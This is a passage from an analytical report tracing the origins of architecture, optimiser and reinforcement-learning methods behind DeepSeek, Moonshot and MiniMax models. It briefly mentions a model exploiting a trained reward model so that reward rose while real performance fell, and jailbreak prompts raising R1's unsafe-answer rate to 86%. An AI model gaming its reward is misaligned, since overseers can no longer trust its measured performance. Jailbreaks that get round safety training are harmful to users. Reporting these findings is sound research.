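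Fixed-size memory can't reproduce a long text exactly, so Moonshot puts one layer of full latent attention after every three delta layers. Only a quarter of the layers then keep a growing cache, which is the basis for Moonshot's figure of up to 75% less cache.

In *Kimi Linear* (2025; Chinese version *Kimi 线性*, 2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the mixture more carefully than DeepSeek tested V4's attention. They trained small models with the same compute budget but different mixtures, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 5.65 with three delta layers to one full layer, 5.77 with full latent attention in every layer, and 5.82 with fifteen delta layers to one full layer.

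It then trained three larger models of equal size on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used latent attention throughout, one mixed it with Gated DeltaNet, and one mixed it with Kimi Delta Attention.

| Test | Latent attention only | With Gated DeltaNet | With Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
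| EvalPlus (coding) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (finding facts in 128,000 tokens) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Moonshot's version did best overall, though not on every test. At a million tokens it also produced each new token in 1.84 milliseconds, compared with 11.48 for latent attention alone. The Gated DeltaNet mixture was about as fast, so the speed comes from the older idea of a fixed-size memory, and Moonshot's own contribution was better quality.

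Zhang and colleagues had also removed the usual position encoding from the full-attention layers, leaving the delta layers to keep track of word order. When they put the encoding back, the long-text average fell to 51.8, slightly below latent attention alone. The advantage on long texts therefore depends on both using delta layers and removing the encoding.

The new design needed about 1.16 times less training compute than latent attention to reach the same quality. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for K3 over K2. If the factor of 1.16 also held at K3's size, it would explain about a sixth of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the design's benefit comes when customers use the model on long texts.

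Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 is essentially a much larger version of this design. It has 69 delta layers and 24 latent-attention layers. In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced the latent-attention layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, so its flagship now combines methods from two Chinese laboratories.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

On 30 October 2025, the day Moonshot published its paper, MiniMax (2025) explained why it had abandoned a similar approach. Its earlier models had mixed full attention with its own version of linear attention. For M2 it went back to full attention in every layer because it judged that designs needing less computation were not yet clearly better in a real product.

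The mixture had looked as good as full attention in small models and on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at problems that require combining several pieces of information. MiniMax developed tests for that weakness and improved the mixture until it seemed to catch up, but couldn't rule out other weaknesses at still larger scales. Linear attention was also more sensitive to rounding, which had caused serious trouble during reinforcement learning for MiniMax's M1 model. In theory, a fixed-size memory needs less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax found the software too immature to achieve that in practice.

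MiniMax also tried converting a trained model so that some of its attention covered only a window of recent tokens. Quality fell as texts got longer. MiniMax concluded that the attention heads that connect distant tokens form early in pre-training, and that later training can hardly change them. DeepSeek successfully converted a finished model, perhaps because its indexer can still select any earlier token, while a fixed window excludes all tokens before it.

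MiniMax's experience is a reason to be cautious about the Kimi Linear results, which came from a model with only 3 billion active parameters. K3 has about 104 billion and ranked third in the world at launch, so the mixture evidently doesn't prevent a model from coming close to the frontier. Finding out whether K3 would have been better with full attention would require training a second model of the same size.

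MiniMax kept working on attention that needs less compute, and VentureBeat reports that its next series, M3, uses a new sparse design. The company could have avoided these changes of course by following a proven method, but none was public. In February 2024, Google had announced a model that could process a million tokens, but it did not publish how the model's attention worked. Chinese developers therefore knew that very long inputs were possible but still had to work out for themselves how to process them with less compute.

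## Tracing the rest of the architecture and the optimiser

Besides attention, a model's cost depends on how it divides its work among experts, how it passes information from layer to layer, how many bits the chips use for each number, and which optimiser updates the parameters. A table of origins lists these components and records separately who first published each idea and who first made it work in a very large model.

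### Building the table

The first step is to list every component that differs from a plain Transformer, using the developer's technical report or an open-weight model's published settings. The next is to follow the citations for each component back to the earliest paper that describes the mechanism, which may be older than the one the developer mentions first. The V3 report, for example, cites a 2024 Meta paper for multi-token prediction (training a model to predict more than the next token), while the V4 report also cites a 2020 Microsoft paper. The third step is to identify the first known large model to use the idea and the changes the Chinese laboratory made. The last is to grade the component, preferably using an ablation that isolates those changes.

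The table does this for V3, V4 and K3, leaving out latent and delta attention. "At scale" means a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

| Component | First publication | First known use at scale | What the Chinese laboratory changed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (all three models) | Jacobs and colleagues, 1991; Google's version for language models, 2017 | Google's GShard, 2020 | DeepSeek made the experts smaller and kept some always active | Improvement |
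| Balancing the load among experts (all three) | Google, 2017 | GShard, 2020 | DeepSeek replaced a training penalty with a bias for each expert | Improvement |
| Multi-token prediction (V3, V4) | Microsoft, 2020; Meta, 2024 | V3, 2024 | DeepSeek's extra predictions build on one another | Improvement |
| Training in 8-bit numbers (V3) | Nvidia, Arm and Intel, 2022 | V3, 2024 | DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups and corrected rounding in long sums | Improvement |
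| Muon optimiser (V4, K3) | Keller Jordan and colleagues, 2024 | Kimi K2, 2025 | Moonshot added weight decay and rescaled the updates | Improvement |
| Hyper-connections (V4) | ByteDance, 2024 | V4, 2026 | DeepSeek limited how much the connections can amplify a signal | Improvement |
| Latent mixture of experts (K3) | Nvidia, 2025 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 | Moonshot used more experts and a new way to balance them | Reimplementation |
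| Attention residuals (K3) | Moonshot, 2026 | K3, 2026 | Moonshot's own version of an older idea | Improvement |
| Rotary position embedding (V3, V4) | Jianlin Su and colleagues, Shenzhen, 2021 | Google's PaLM, 2022 | Chinese in origin | New method |

Six of the nine ideas began outside China, but for three of those six (multi-token prediction, 8-bit training and Muon), a Chinese laboratory documented the first use at scale. Moonshot published its work on Muon only two months after Jordan's description, and V3 came out only eight months after Meta's paper on multi-token prediction.

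### Smaller experts

In each layer, the router in Google's GShard sent a token to the two experts it scored highest. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual set of 8 or 16 large experts has two problems: each expert receives such varied tokens that it cannot specialise, and several experts learn the same common knowledge.

They therefore cut every expert into four and had the router choose four times as many, which leaves the amount of calculation unchanged. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion. They also made some experts shared, so that every token uses them and the others need not store common knowledge. The output of a layer is then:

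output = u + sum over shared experts of E(u) + sum over chosen experts i of gᵢ × Eᵢ(u)

Here u is the list of numbers representing the token as it enters the layer, E is an expert's calculation, and gᵢ is the router's score for expert i.

Dai and colleagues tested the design by training small models on the same 100 billion tokens. Loss is the average prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Calculation per 2,000 tokens (trillion FLOP) | Loss |
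|---|---|---|
| GShard | 4.3 | 1.867 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times larger | 5.8 | 1.808 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 4.3 | 1.808 |
| All expert parameters active for every token | 24.6 | 1.806 |

DeepSeek's design matched the larger GShard with about a quarter less calculation, and nearly matched a model that used all its parameters all the time. In an ablation, adding one shared expert to GShard raised most scores, and so did splitting the experts, first in two and then in four. When the team switched off the shared expert in a finished model and let the router pick one more ordinary expert instead, the loss rose to 2.414. This is weaker evidence, because a model trained to use a component performs worse without it, so the test doesn't show how a model trained without a shared expert would have performed.

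A larger, 16-billion-parameter version needed about 40% of the computation of DeepSeek's ordinary 7-billion-parameter model and scored about the same on most tests, though it was three to five points worse on broad multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese. Dai and colleagues credit the prototype of the shared expert to a 2022 Microsoft paper, whose developers had introduced it for engineering reasons. K3 contains both of DeepSeek's changes. According to Moonshot's model card, each token uses 2 shared experts and 16 of the 896 others.

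Routers tend to favour a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle while the chips that hold the popular experts finish. Google added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its real task. V3 instead gives each expert a bias that the router adds to its score when choosing experts. After every training step, the bias goes down a little if the expert had too many tokens and up if it had too few. The bias affects only the choice, and the weight gᵢ still comes from the original score. DeepSeek calls this a pioneering strategy, and on a generous reading it might count as a new method, though DeepSeek kept a very small penalty as a safeguard. Moonshot uses another approach in K3. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, describes it as deriving the allocation from quantiles of the router's scores.

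### Predicting further ahead in 8-bit numbers

Multi-token prediction gives a model more to learn from the same text because the model makes several predictions at each position. Meta's version makes the extra predictions in parallel, each from its own output component. In V3, each extra prediction comes from a small module that takes in the previous prediction's internal state and the token just before its target, so it never has to skip over a token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the developer can discard the module after training or use it to draft tokens in advance, which speeds up the model's answers. DeepSeek kept the method unchanged in V4.

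Training in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can in theory double the speed of a chip's arithmetic, and it saves memory, but rounding can cause errors. An 8-bit format covers a narrow range of sizes, so developers first scale each table of numbers to fit. If a table has one scale, a single very large entry can push the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every group of 128 numbers in the data flowing through the model and for every 128 × 128 block of weights, so an outlier affects only the numbers in its own group or block.

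The H800 chip's second weakness was that it kept only about 14 bits of the running total when adding up long series of 8-bit products. In DeepSeek's test with 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. To reduce the error, the engineers moved the partial total into a 32-bit register after every 128 terms. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. DeepSeek did not train a 16-bit version of V3, so the effect at full size is unknown.

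Nvidia had already announced that its next chips would support scaling in small groups. DeepSeek made the idea work on older hardware that lacked this support.

### Muon

An optimiser turns gradients into updates. The gradient of a table of weights is a table of the same shape that gives, for each weight, the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, chooses the size of the step separately for each weight. Muon treats the table as a whole:

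M ← μM + G

O ≈ UVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ

W ← W − ηO

G is the new gradient, and M is a running total that keeps a share μ (usually 0.95) of its previous value. W is the table of weights and η is the step size. The second line uses the fact that any table can be split into independent directions, and Σ lists the strength of each. Muon drops Σ, which gives every direction the same strength, so training doesn't concentrate on a few dominant ones.

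Splitting the table exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result by repeating one calculation five times. Each round changes a direction's strength s to:

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

A direction that starts at 0.05 goes to 0.17, 0.57, 1.20, 0.94 and then 0.76. One that starts ten times stronger, at 0.5, ends at 0.77.

Jordan and six colleagues released the Muon optimiser in late 2024, and its GitHub page links it to an older one, Shampoo. The maintainers of PyTorch, which is widely used to build models, report that Muon trained small models 35% faster than AdamW in a speed contest, and reached the level of a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 25% faster. Nobody had shown that it worked for much larger models.

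In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot found that Muon's advantage shrank as models grew and training lengthened. One cause was that the weights grew too large for 16-bit numbers to represent precisely. The team addressed this with weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

The other cause was the shape of the tables. After Muon equalises the strengths, a table with A rows and B columns has min(A, B) directions of strength 1. Its squared entries therefore add up to min(A, B), and because it has A × B entries, the typical entry is 1/√max(A, B). A table whose longer side is 10,000 gets changes of about 0.01, while one whose longer side is 100 gets changes of about 0.1, ten times larger. Large tables then learn too slowly and small ones become unstable. Moonshot cancelled the difference and matched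 the result to AdamW's usual step, so the full rule became:

W ← W − η (0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λW)

λ sets the strength of the weight decay. Developers could now reuse step sizes they had already tuned for AdamW.

For the ablation, Moonshot trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the efficient amount, using AdamW, plain Muon and Muon with weight decay. Plain Muon was ahead at first but lost ground as some weights grew too large. Muon with weight decay ended with the lowest error. In a series of models of different sizes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's FLOP for the same performance. If that saving held for the largest models, it would equal about eight months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, which is a factor of 2.7 a year.

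Outside evidence supports the direction of this result more than its size. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, and that its lead grew when each training step processed more text. Such comparisons depend heavily on tuning. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a later change to Muon's weight decay and found that about 90% of the change's advantage disappeared once the standard version was tuned just as carefully. However, the models were tiny, and the share of the advantage that remained grew with model size.

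Doubts about whether Muon would work at large scale continued into 2025. *Dion* (2025), which proposed a different optimiser, estimated that Muon's own calculations would slow a training run the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, because existing software repeated them on many chips. That year Moonshot used a variant called MuonClip to train the trillion-parameter K2, and by 2026 Microsoft had used Muon for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

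DeepSeek adopted Muon in V4 with a more exact approximation. It runs eight rounds with Jordan's coefficients, then two with others that bring every strength very close to 1. Those last two rounds would take the 0.76 above to 0.99 and then 1.00. Moonshot had tried ten rounds of the original calculation and got a more accurate result, but saw no benefit in the finished model. *DeepSeek-V4* reports faster and more stable training with Muon but attributes this to the optimiser as a whole, so it isn't clear whether the extra rounds mattered.

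Moonshot acknowledges in its paper that another group added weight decay to Muon at about the same time. It also acknowledges that Jordan's code already contained a scaling factor equivalent to Moonshot's when all the tables have the same number of columns, and that two other groups were discussing the problem. PyTorch's documentation now lists both Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's as options.

### Keeping hyper-connections stable

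In a Transformer, each layer adds its result to what it received:

x ← x + F(x)

This residual connection lets the original signal pass through dozens of layers unchanged, which keeps training stable. It comes from a 2015 paper on image recognition by researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, so a table of origins needs to use the label "Chinese" carefully.

ByteDance's hyper-connections, published in 2024, replace the single stream of numbers with several parallel ones, typically four, and let the model learn how to mix them:

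X ← B X + C F(A X)

X now holds four streams. A combines them into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B, a 4 × 4 table of numbers, mixes the streams with one another. The layer does no more work than before, because its input has the same width. The mixing uses only 24 numbers for each token, 16 in B and 4 each in A and C.

But the signal passes through one B after another, so amplification compounds. If each layer amplified the signal by 14%, sixty layers would amplify it about 2,600 times. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek. The combined amplification from the mixing tables reached peaks of about 3,000 times, and the training error jumped around step 12,000.

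Their solution requires every number in B to be zero or more, and every row and column to add up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Because each column adds up to 1, the total across the streams stays the same. Multiplying two such tables gives a third that meets the same conditions, so the limit holds for any number of layers.

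To enforce the constraint, the model first calculates an unrestricted B and exponentiates every entry to make it positive. It then divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum, for 20 rounds. This satisfies the constraint only approximately, and the largest amplification in the 27-billion-parameter model was about 1.6. After DeepSeek optimised its software, the four streams added 6.7% to training time.

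Xie and colleagues compared the three designs on eight tests, four of which appear here with the average of all eight.

| Test | Residual connection | Hyper-connections | DeepSeek's constrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
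| Average of eight tests | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

ByteDance's idea accounts for about four-fifths of the gain in the average. DeepSeek's constraint added less than a point. Its value is in stability, without which a developer would hardly risk a run costing millions. A separate ablation of ByteDance's three mixing tables shows that the constraint acts on B, the table that gives most of the benefit. Letting the model learn B alone lowered the loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 for learning all three.

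*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) accepts that DeepSeek's constraint restores stability but argues that it limits what the connections can express, and proposes a looser one. DeepSeek used its own version in V4, but it changed so many other things in that model that V4's scores are weak evidence of how well the connections work.

### What K3 borrowed and what Moonshot added

K3's latent mixture of experts compresses the experts' input, much as latent attention compresses the cache. K3 represents each token with 7,168 numbers. The model compresses these to 3,584 before passing them to the experts, then expands the experts' combined output back to 7,168. Each expert therefore has three tables of 3,584 × 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters in total. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts hold 2.7 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Without compression,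 the same experts would need 5.4 trillion.

Raschka calls the design essentially the same as the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Moonshot added its balancing method and an unusually large pool of experts, and says the resulting design is one reason K3 scales 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the claimed gain comes from Nvidia's idea.

Attention residuals are closer to being Moonshot's own. An ordinary residual connection adds up the results of all earlier layers with equal weight. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* compares this to older language models that had to squeeze a whole sentence into one running summary, until attention let them look back at individual words. Moonshot uses the same remedy across layers:

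input to a layer = sum over earlier outputs i of softmax(w · vᵢ) × vᵢ

Here vᵢ is an earlier output, which the model normalises before scoring it, and w is a list of numbers the layer learns. The weights depend on the token, so different tokens can draw on different layers.

Keeping every layer's output would take too much memory during training, so K3 groups its 93 layers into eight blocks and stores one summary for each completed block. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts at most nine sources available to any layer (the original input, the summaries and the running total of the current block). The learned lists account for about 1.3 million of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka, citing Moonshot's report, says the method uses about 4% more training compute and 2% more inference compute, and brings a small but consistent improvement.

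In 2016, an image-recognition design called DenseNet connected each layer to all earlier ones, and in 2025 MUDDFormer made such connections depend on the input. Moonshot improved on both by using softmax attention over layers, in blocks small enough for a model of this size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, describes the same block method with some adjustments.

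### A Chinese method that spread early

Most language models mark a token's position with rotary position embedding, a method that came from China. Jianlin Su, then at the Shenzhen company Zhuiyi Technology, proposed it with several colleagues in 2021. It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating two vectors by the same amount leaves the angle between them unchanged, so when a model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, their positions affect the score only through the distance m − n.

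Google used rotary position embedding in PaLM in 2022, and Meta used it in Llama the following year. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, so some of them got a method that had started in Shenzhen through an American company's model. It counts as a new method on this report's scale, and it appeared before the export controls, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. It is therefore evidence against the view that Chinese researchers only follow.

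Su later joined Moonshot, where he was a main author of the Muon paper. PyPI, a library of software packages, lists his explanations of Muon next to Jordan's original work. K3 doesn't use his rotary method in any of its layers.

### Improvement or invention?

Most entries in the table are other people's ideas that a Chinese laboratory made work at scale. One view is that this is improvement, however difficult. Muon and hyper-connections had already given better results in small models, and the repairs used familiar tools. AdamW has had weight decay since 2017, and the procedure that balances rows and columns dates from 1967. Several groups arrived at similar corrections to Muon within months, which suggests that any strong team could have taken the next step.

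The other view is that whoever gets a method to work in large models, where it used to break, has invented something. On this view, finding that the mixing tables amplified signals 3,000 times, and choosing a constraint that still holds when the tables from any number of layers are multiplied together, was research in its own right. People judge American work this way too. GPT-3 was mostly a known design at far larger scale, and few people call it an imitation.

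The comparison with GPT-3 also shows where the second view is weakest. GPT-3 earned its reputation through a new capability, while the scale-ups in the table only made known capabilities cheaper or training more reliable. Moonshot's changes left Muon's central mechanism alone, so "improvement" describes them well. DeepSeek's constraint on hyper-connections has a stronger claim to be an invention because it adds a mechanism that ByteDance's design lacked, though most of the measured gain came from ByteDance's design. Neither case was plain copying. A laboratory that copied Muon unchanged would have seen the optimiser's advantage shrink as the model grew.

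## Tracing the reasoning methods to their sources

Moonshot and DeepSeek could read papers on Muon and hyper-connections before improving on them, but they had no such paper for reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek roughly matched it with R1. This makes R1 harder to classify than the architecture work, because DeepSeek knew that a working method existed but had to find one itself.

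### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) said the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to make o1 better at using its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Two charts showed accuracy rising smoothly with compute, one for the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other for the compute used to answer each question. OpenAI also described skills the model had learned, such as correcting mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones and changing approach, and printed several full chains as examples.

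The main evidence was o1's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong US high-school students. Every answer is a whole number, so a simple program can mark it. On the 2024 problems, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o got 9% right and o1 got 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a trained scoring model raised it to 93%.

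OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the way it scored answers during training, and the training questions. Users of o1 saw only a summary of each chain of thought. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the full chains, including "competitive advantage" and its wish to monitor chains that it had not trained to look acceptable.

Some of the public clues were misleading. DeepSeek tried rewarding each step of a solution separately and tree search, which explores many possible continuations, and abandoned both. The use of a trained scoring model in the AIME result had suggested that such models were important, as had a 2023 OpenAI paper on step-by-step rewards. Google's Go-playing programs had made tree search another obvious candidate.

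### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is older than o1. The company introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (February 2024), a paper about a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters.

The usual algorithm at the time was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict the final score from a partial answer. It then makes answers that score higher than predicted more probable. The second model takes up memory and compute, and predicting the score is especially hard with long chains of thought, because the main model may later correct an early mistake.

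GRPO needs no second model. It has the main model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, which determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, scoring 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one.

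| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | none | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but a question that the model always or never solves has no effect. The model must therefore already be able to solve some of the questions. If it solves a question once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 tries has a 15% chance of containing a correct answer. If it solves the question once in ten tries, the chance is 81%.

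Training then increases this quantity:

average over answers of [ min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ) × Aᵢ) − β × drift ]

ρᵢ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The clip keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that one group of answers can't change the model too much. If ε is 0.2, a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73 contributes at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08, however much more probable it becomes. Drift measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving.

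GRPO improved on known methods. Researchers in the Netherlands had used the average of several samples as a baseline in 2019, and the idea of making high-scoring outputs more probable goes back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a small model, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO but came close once the team tuned it. GRPO's advantage is that it needs less memory and tuning, which matters most to a company short of chips.

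The original version also had a flaw: it divided each answer's reward or penalty by the answer's length in tokens, so a wrong answer ten times as long got a tenth of the penalty per token. Researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore pointed out in 2025 that this could make wrong answers needlessly longer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant called DAPO, which divides by the total length of all the answers in a group instead. DAPO also discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the original and two successors as different ways of handling the group's standard deviation.

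### The R1-Zero experiment

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained V3 model, without the usual training on worked solutions. It also made several changes to its earlier procedure.

| | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | R1-Zero, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, already trained on worked solutions | 671 billion parameters, pre-training only |
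| Scoring | A trained reward model | Fixed rules |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Longest answer allowed | 1,024 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |

The rules gave one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning between the right markers. A program compared final math answers with the known ones and ran tests on code. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for these tasks because the model being trained can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. It saw this happen in another experiment, where the reward kept rising while performance in programming contests fell.

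In each training step, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question. Answers became longer throughout training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

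DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" at which the model suddenly began to write "wait" and re-examine its work. A longer limit on answers probably contributed. "Wait" became much more common after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum answer length, after which DeepSeek reports a jump in both length and performance. The Sea AI Lab researchers also found that V3 sometimes produced such passages before any reinforcement learning. The training seems to have strengthened a pattern that V3 had learned from its pre-training text, which is a useful but less mysterious result.

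R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To build R1, DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and trained V3 on several thousand of them. It then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 further examples. According to Guo and colleagues, training on the first set of examples cut the AIME score to 59.0%, and the later stages brought it back up to 79.8%. DeepSeek gave up some reasoning ability to make the model more usable, and R1 never matched R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, scoring 78.8% against 88.1%.

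### How much came from the starting model

DeepSeek's early attempts used models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which started repeating themselves as their answers got longer and did not improve meaningfully on AIME. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more produced large gains. When DeepSeek ran a similar procedure on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the result scored 47% on AIME, far below R1-Zero. Much of R1's ability therefore came from its base model, V3, and a laboratory that used the same method on a weaker base model would have got a weaker reasoner.

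Size was not the only factor, since DeepSeek also ran the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Alibaba released the base model in August 2024, before o1 came out, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning chains. The experiment shows that the method works without them, although it does not show whether R1 itself used OpenAI's outputs.

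### Other developers at the same time

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released Tulu 3 in November 2024. It had trained Meta's Llama models on mathematics problems and precise instructions, rewarding an answer only if a program could confirm that it was right. Ai2 called this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and published the weights, data and code. An American lab had therefore made the central idea behind R1-Zero's rewards public two months before R1. But Ai2 used the method with PPO as a final stage, after two other kinds of training, and did not get long chains of thought or a score near o1's.

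Moonshot published its Kimi k1.5 paper on the day DeepSeek released R1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot did without tree search, step-by-step rewards and a second model to predict scores, and used the average score of several answers as the baseline. Unlike R1-Zero, k1.5 began with supervised examples. It scored 77.5% on AIME 2024. Moonshot did not release the weights, which is one reason k1.5 got far less attention than R1. Two Chinese companies arrived at similar solutions at the same time, so any strong team that knew what to aim for could probably have found one.

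American companies were following o1 too:

| Developer and model | Release | Days after o1-preview | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 | No weights or method |
| Alibaba QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 | Weights |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 | No weights or method |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | Weights and method |
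| Moonshot Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | Method |
| xAI Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 | No weights or method |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 | No weights or method |

Researchers abroad began to reproduce R1's training within days. Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released TinyZero on 24 January. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle for less than $30, and it learned to check its own work. PPO, GRPO and a third algorithm all worked, which suggests that GRPO was not essential. The company Hugging Face started Open R1 the same month to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had not released. These projects confirmed the mechanism on a small scale, but didn't show that anyone could match R1 cheaply without a model like V3.

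### What peer review changed

R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, as Scientific American noted when *Nature* published the revised paper. In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down wording that made the model sound human and added details about its training data and safety.

In the revised paper, DeepSeek is more candid about R1's style, attributing its vivid, first-person reasoning mainly to its own engineers' choices and warning that the style may win more trust than it deserves. The paper also reports that jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, raised R1's rate of unsafe answers from 25% to 86% when the model ran without an external filter.

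Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper and worked on Open R1, told Scientific American that other labs' attempts suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough to work without OpenAI's outputs. He said he could not be completely certain DeepSeek had not used them. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* notes that the review process let scientists outside the company test whether the results held up, which is rare for a commercial model.

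The review did not make R1 fully reproducible, however. DeepSeek published only samples of its data, and its own edition of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, still has "xxx" where the data's download address should be. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. At 32 questions a step, 10,400 steps cover about 333,000 questions, which DeepSeek equates to 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the reasoning questions the paper lists add up to only about 88,000.

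One researcher challenged the study's rigour and scientific claims in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. The same researcher's *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* asks what standards should apply when companies publish large models as scientific achievements. Reproducibility is a reasonable standard. R1 is harder to reproduce than Tulu 3, and o1 is much harder still to reproduce from OpenAI's account.

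### The argument from known possibility

On 27 December 2024, the day after DeepSeek released V3, Sam Altman wrote on X that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works". He added that it is extremely hard to do something new and risky without knowing whether it will succeed. He named no company, but many readers thought he meant DeepSeek.

The argument fits R1 better than V3 because OpenAI had shown with o1 that reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth a large investment. The table lists what a follower could learn from OpenAI's announcement and what DeepSeek still had to find out.

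| Question | Answer in OpenAI's announcement | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|
| Does more reinforcement learning keep helping? | Yes | Trained for 10,400 steps |
| Do longer chains of thought help? | Yes | Raised the length limit during training |
| Which algorithm works? | None given | Used GRPO, which it already had |
| How should training score answers? | None given | Rejected trained judges in favour of rules |
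| Is tree search necessary? | None given | Tried it and gave it up |
| How capable must the starting model be? | None given | Failed with two small models, then used larger ones |
| Does the model need worked examples first? | None given | Found that it could learn to reason without them |

The first two answers were valuable because a team whose first small models had failed might otherwise have concluded that the approach could not work. Once OpenAI had announced o1, such a team had reason to try a bigger model instead. DeepSeek has not said whether its small models failed before or after the announcement, so it is unclear how much the answers helped it.

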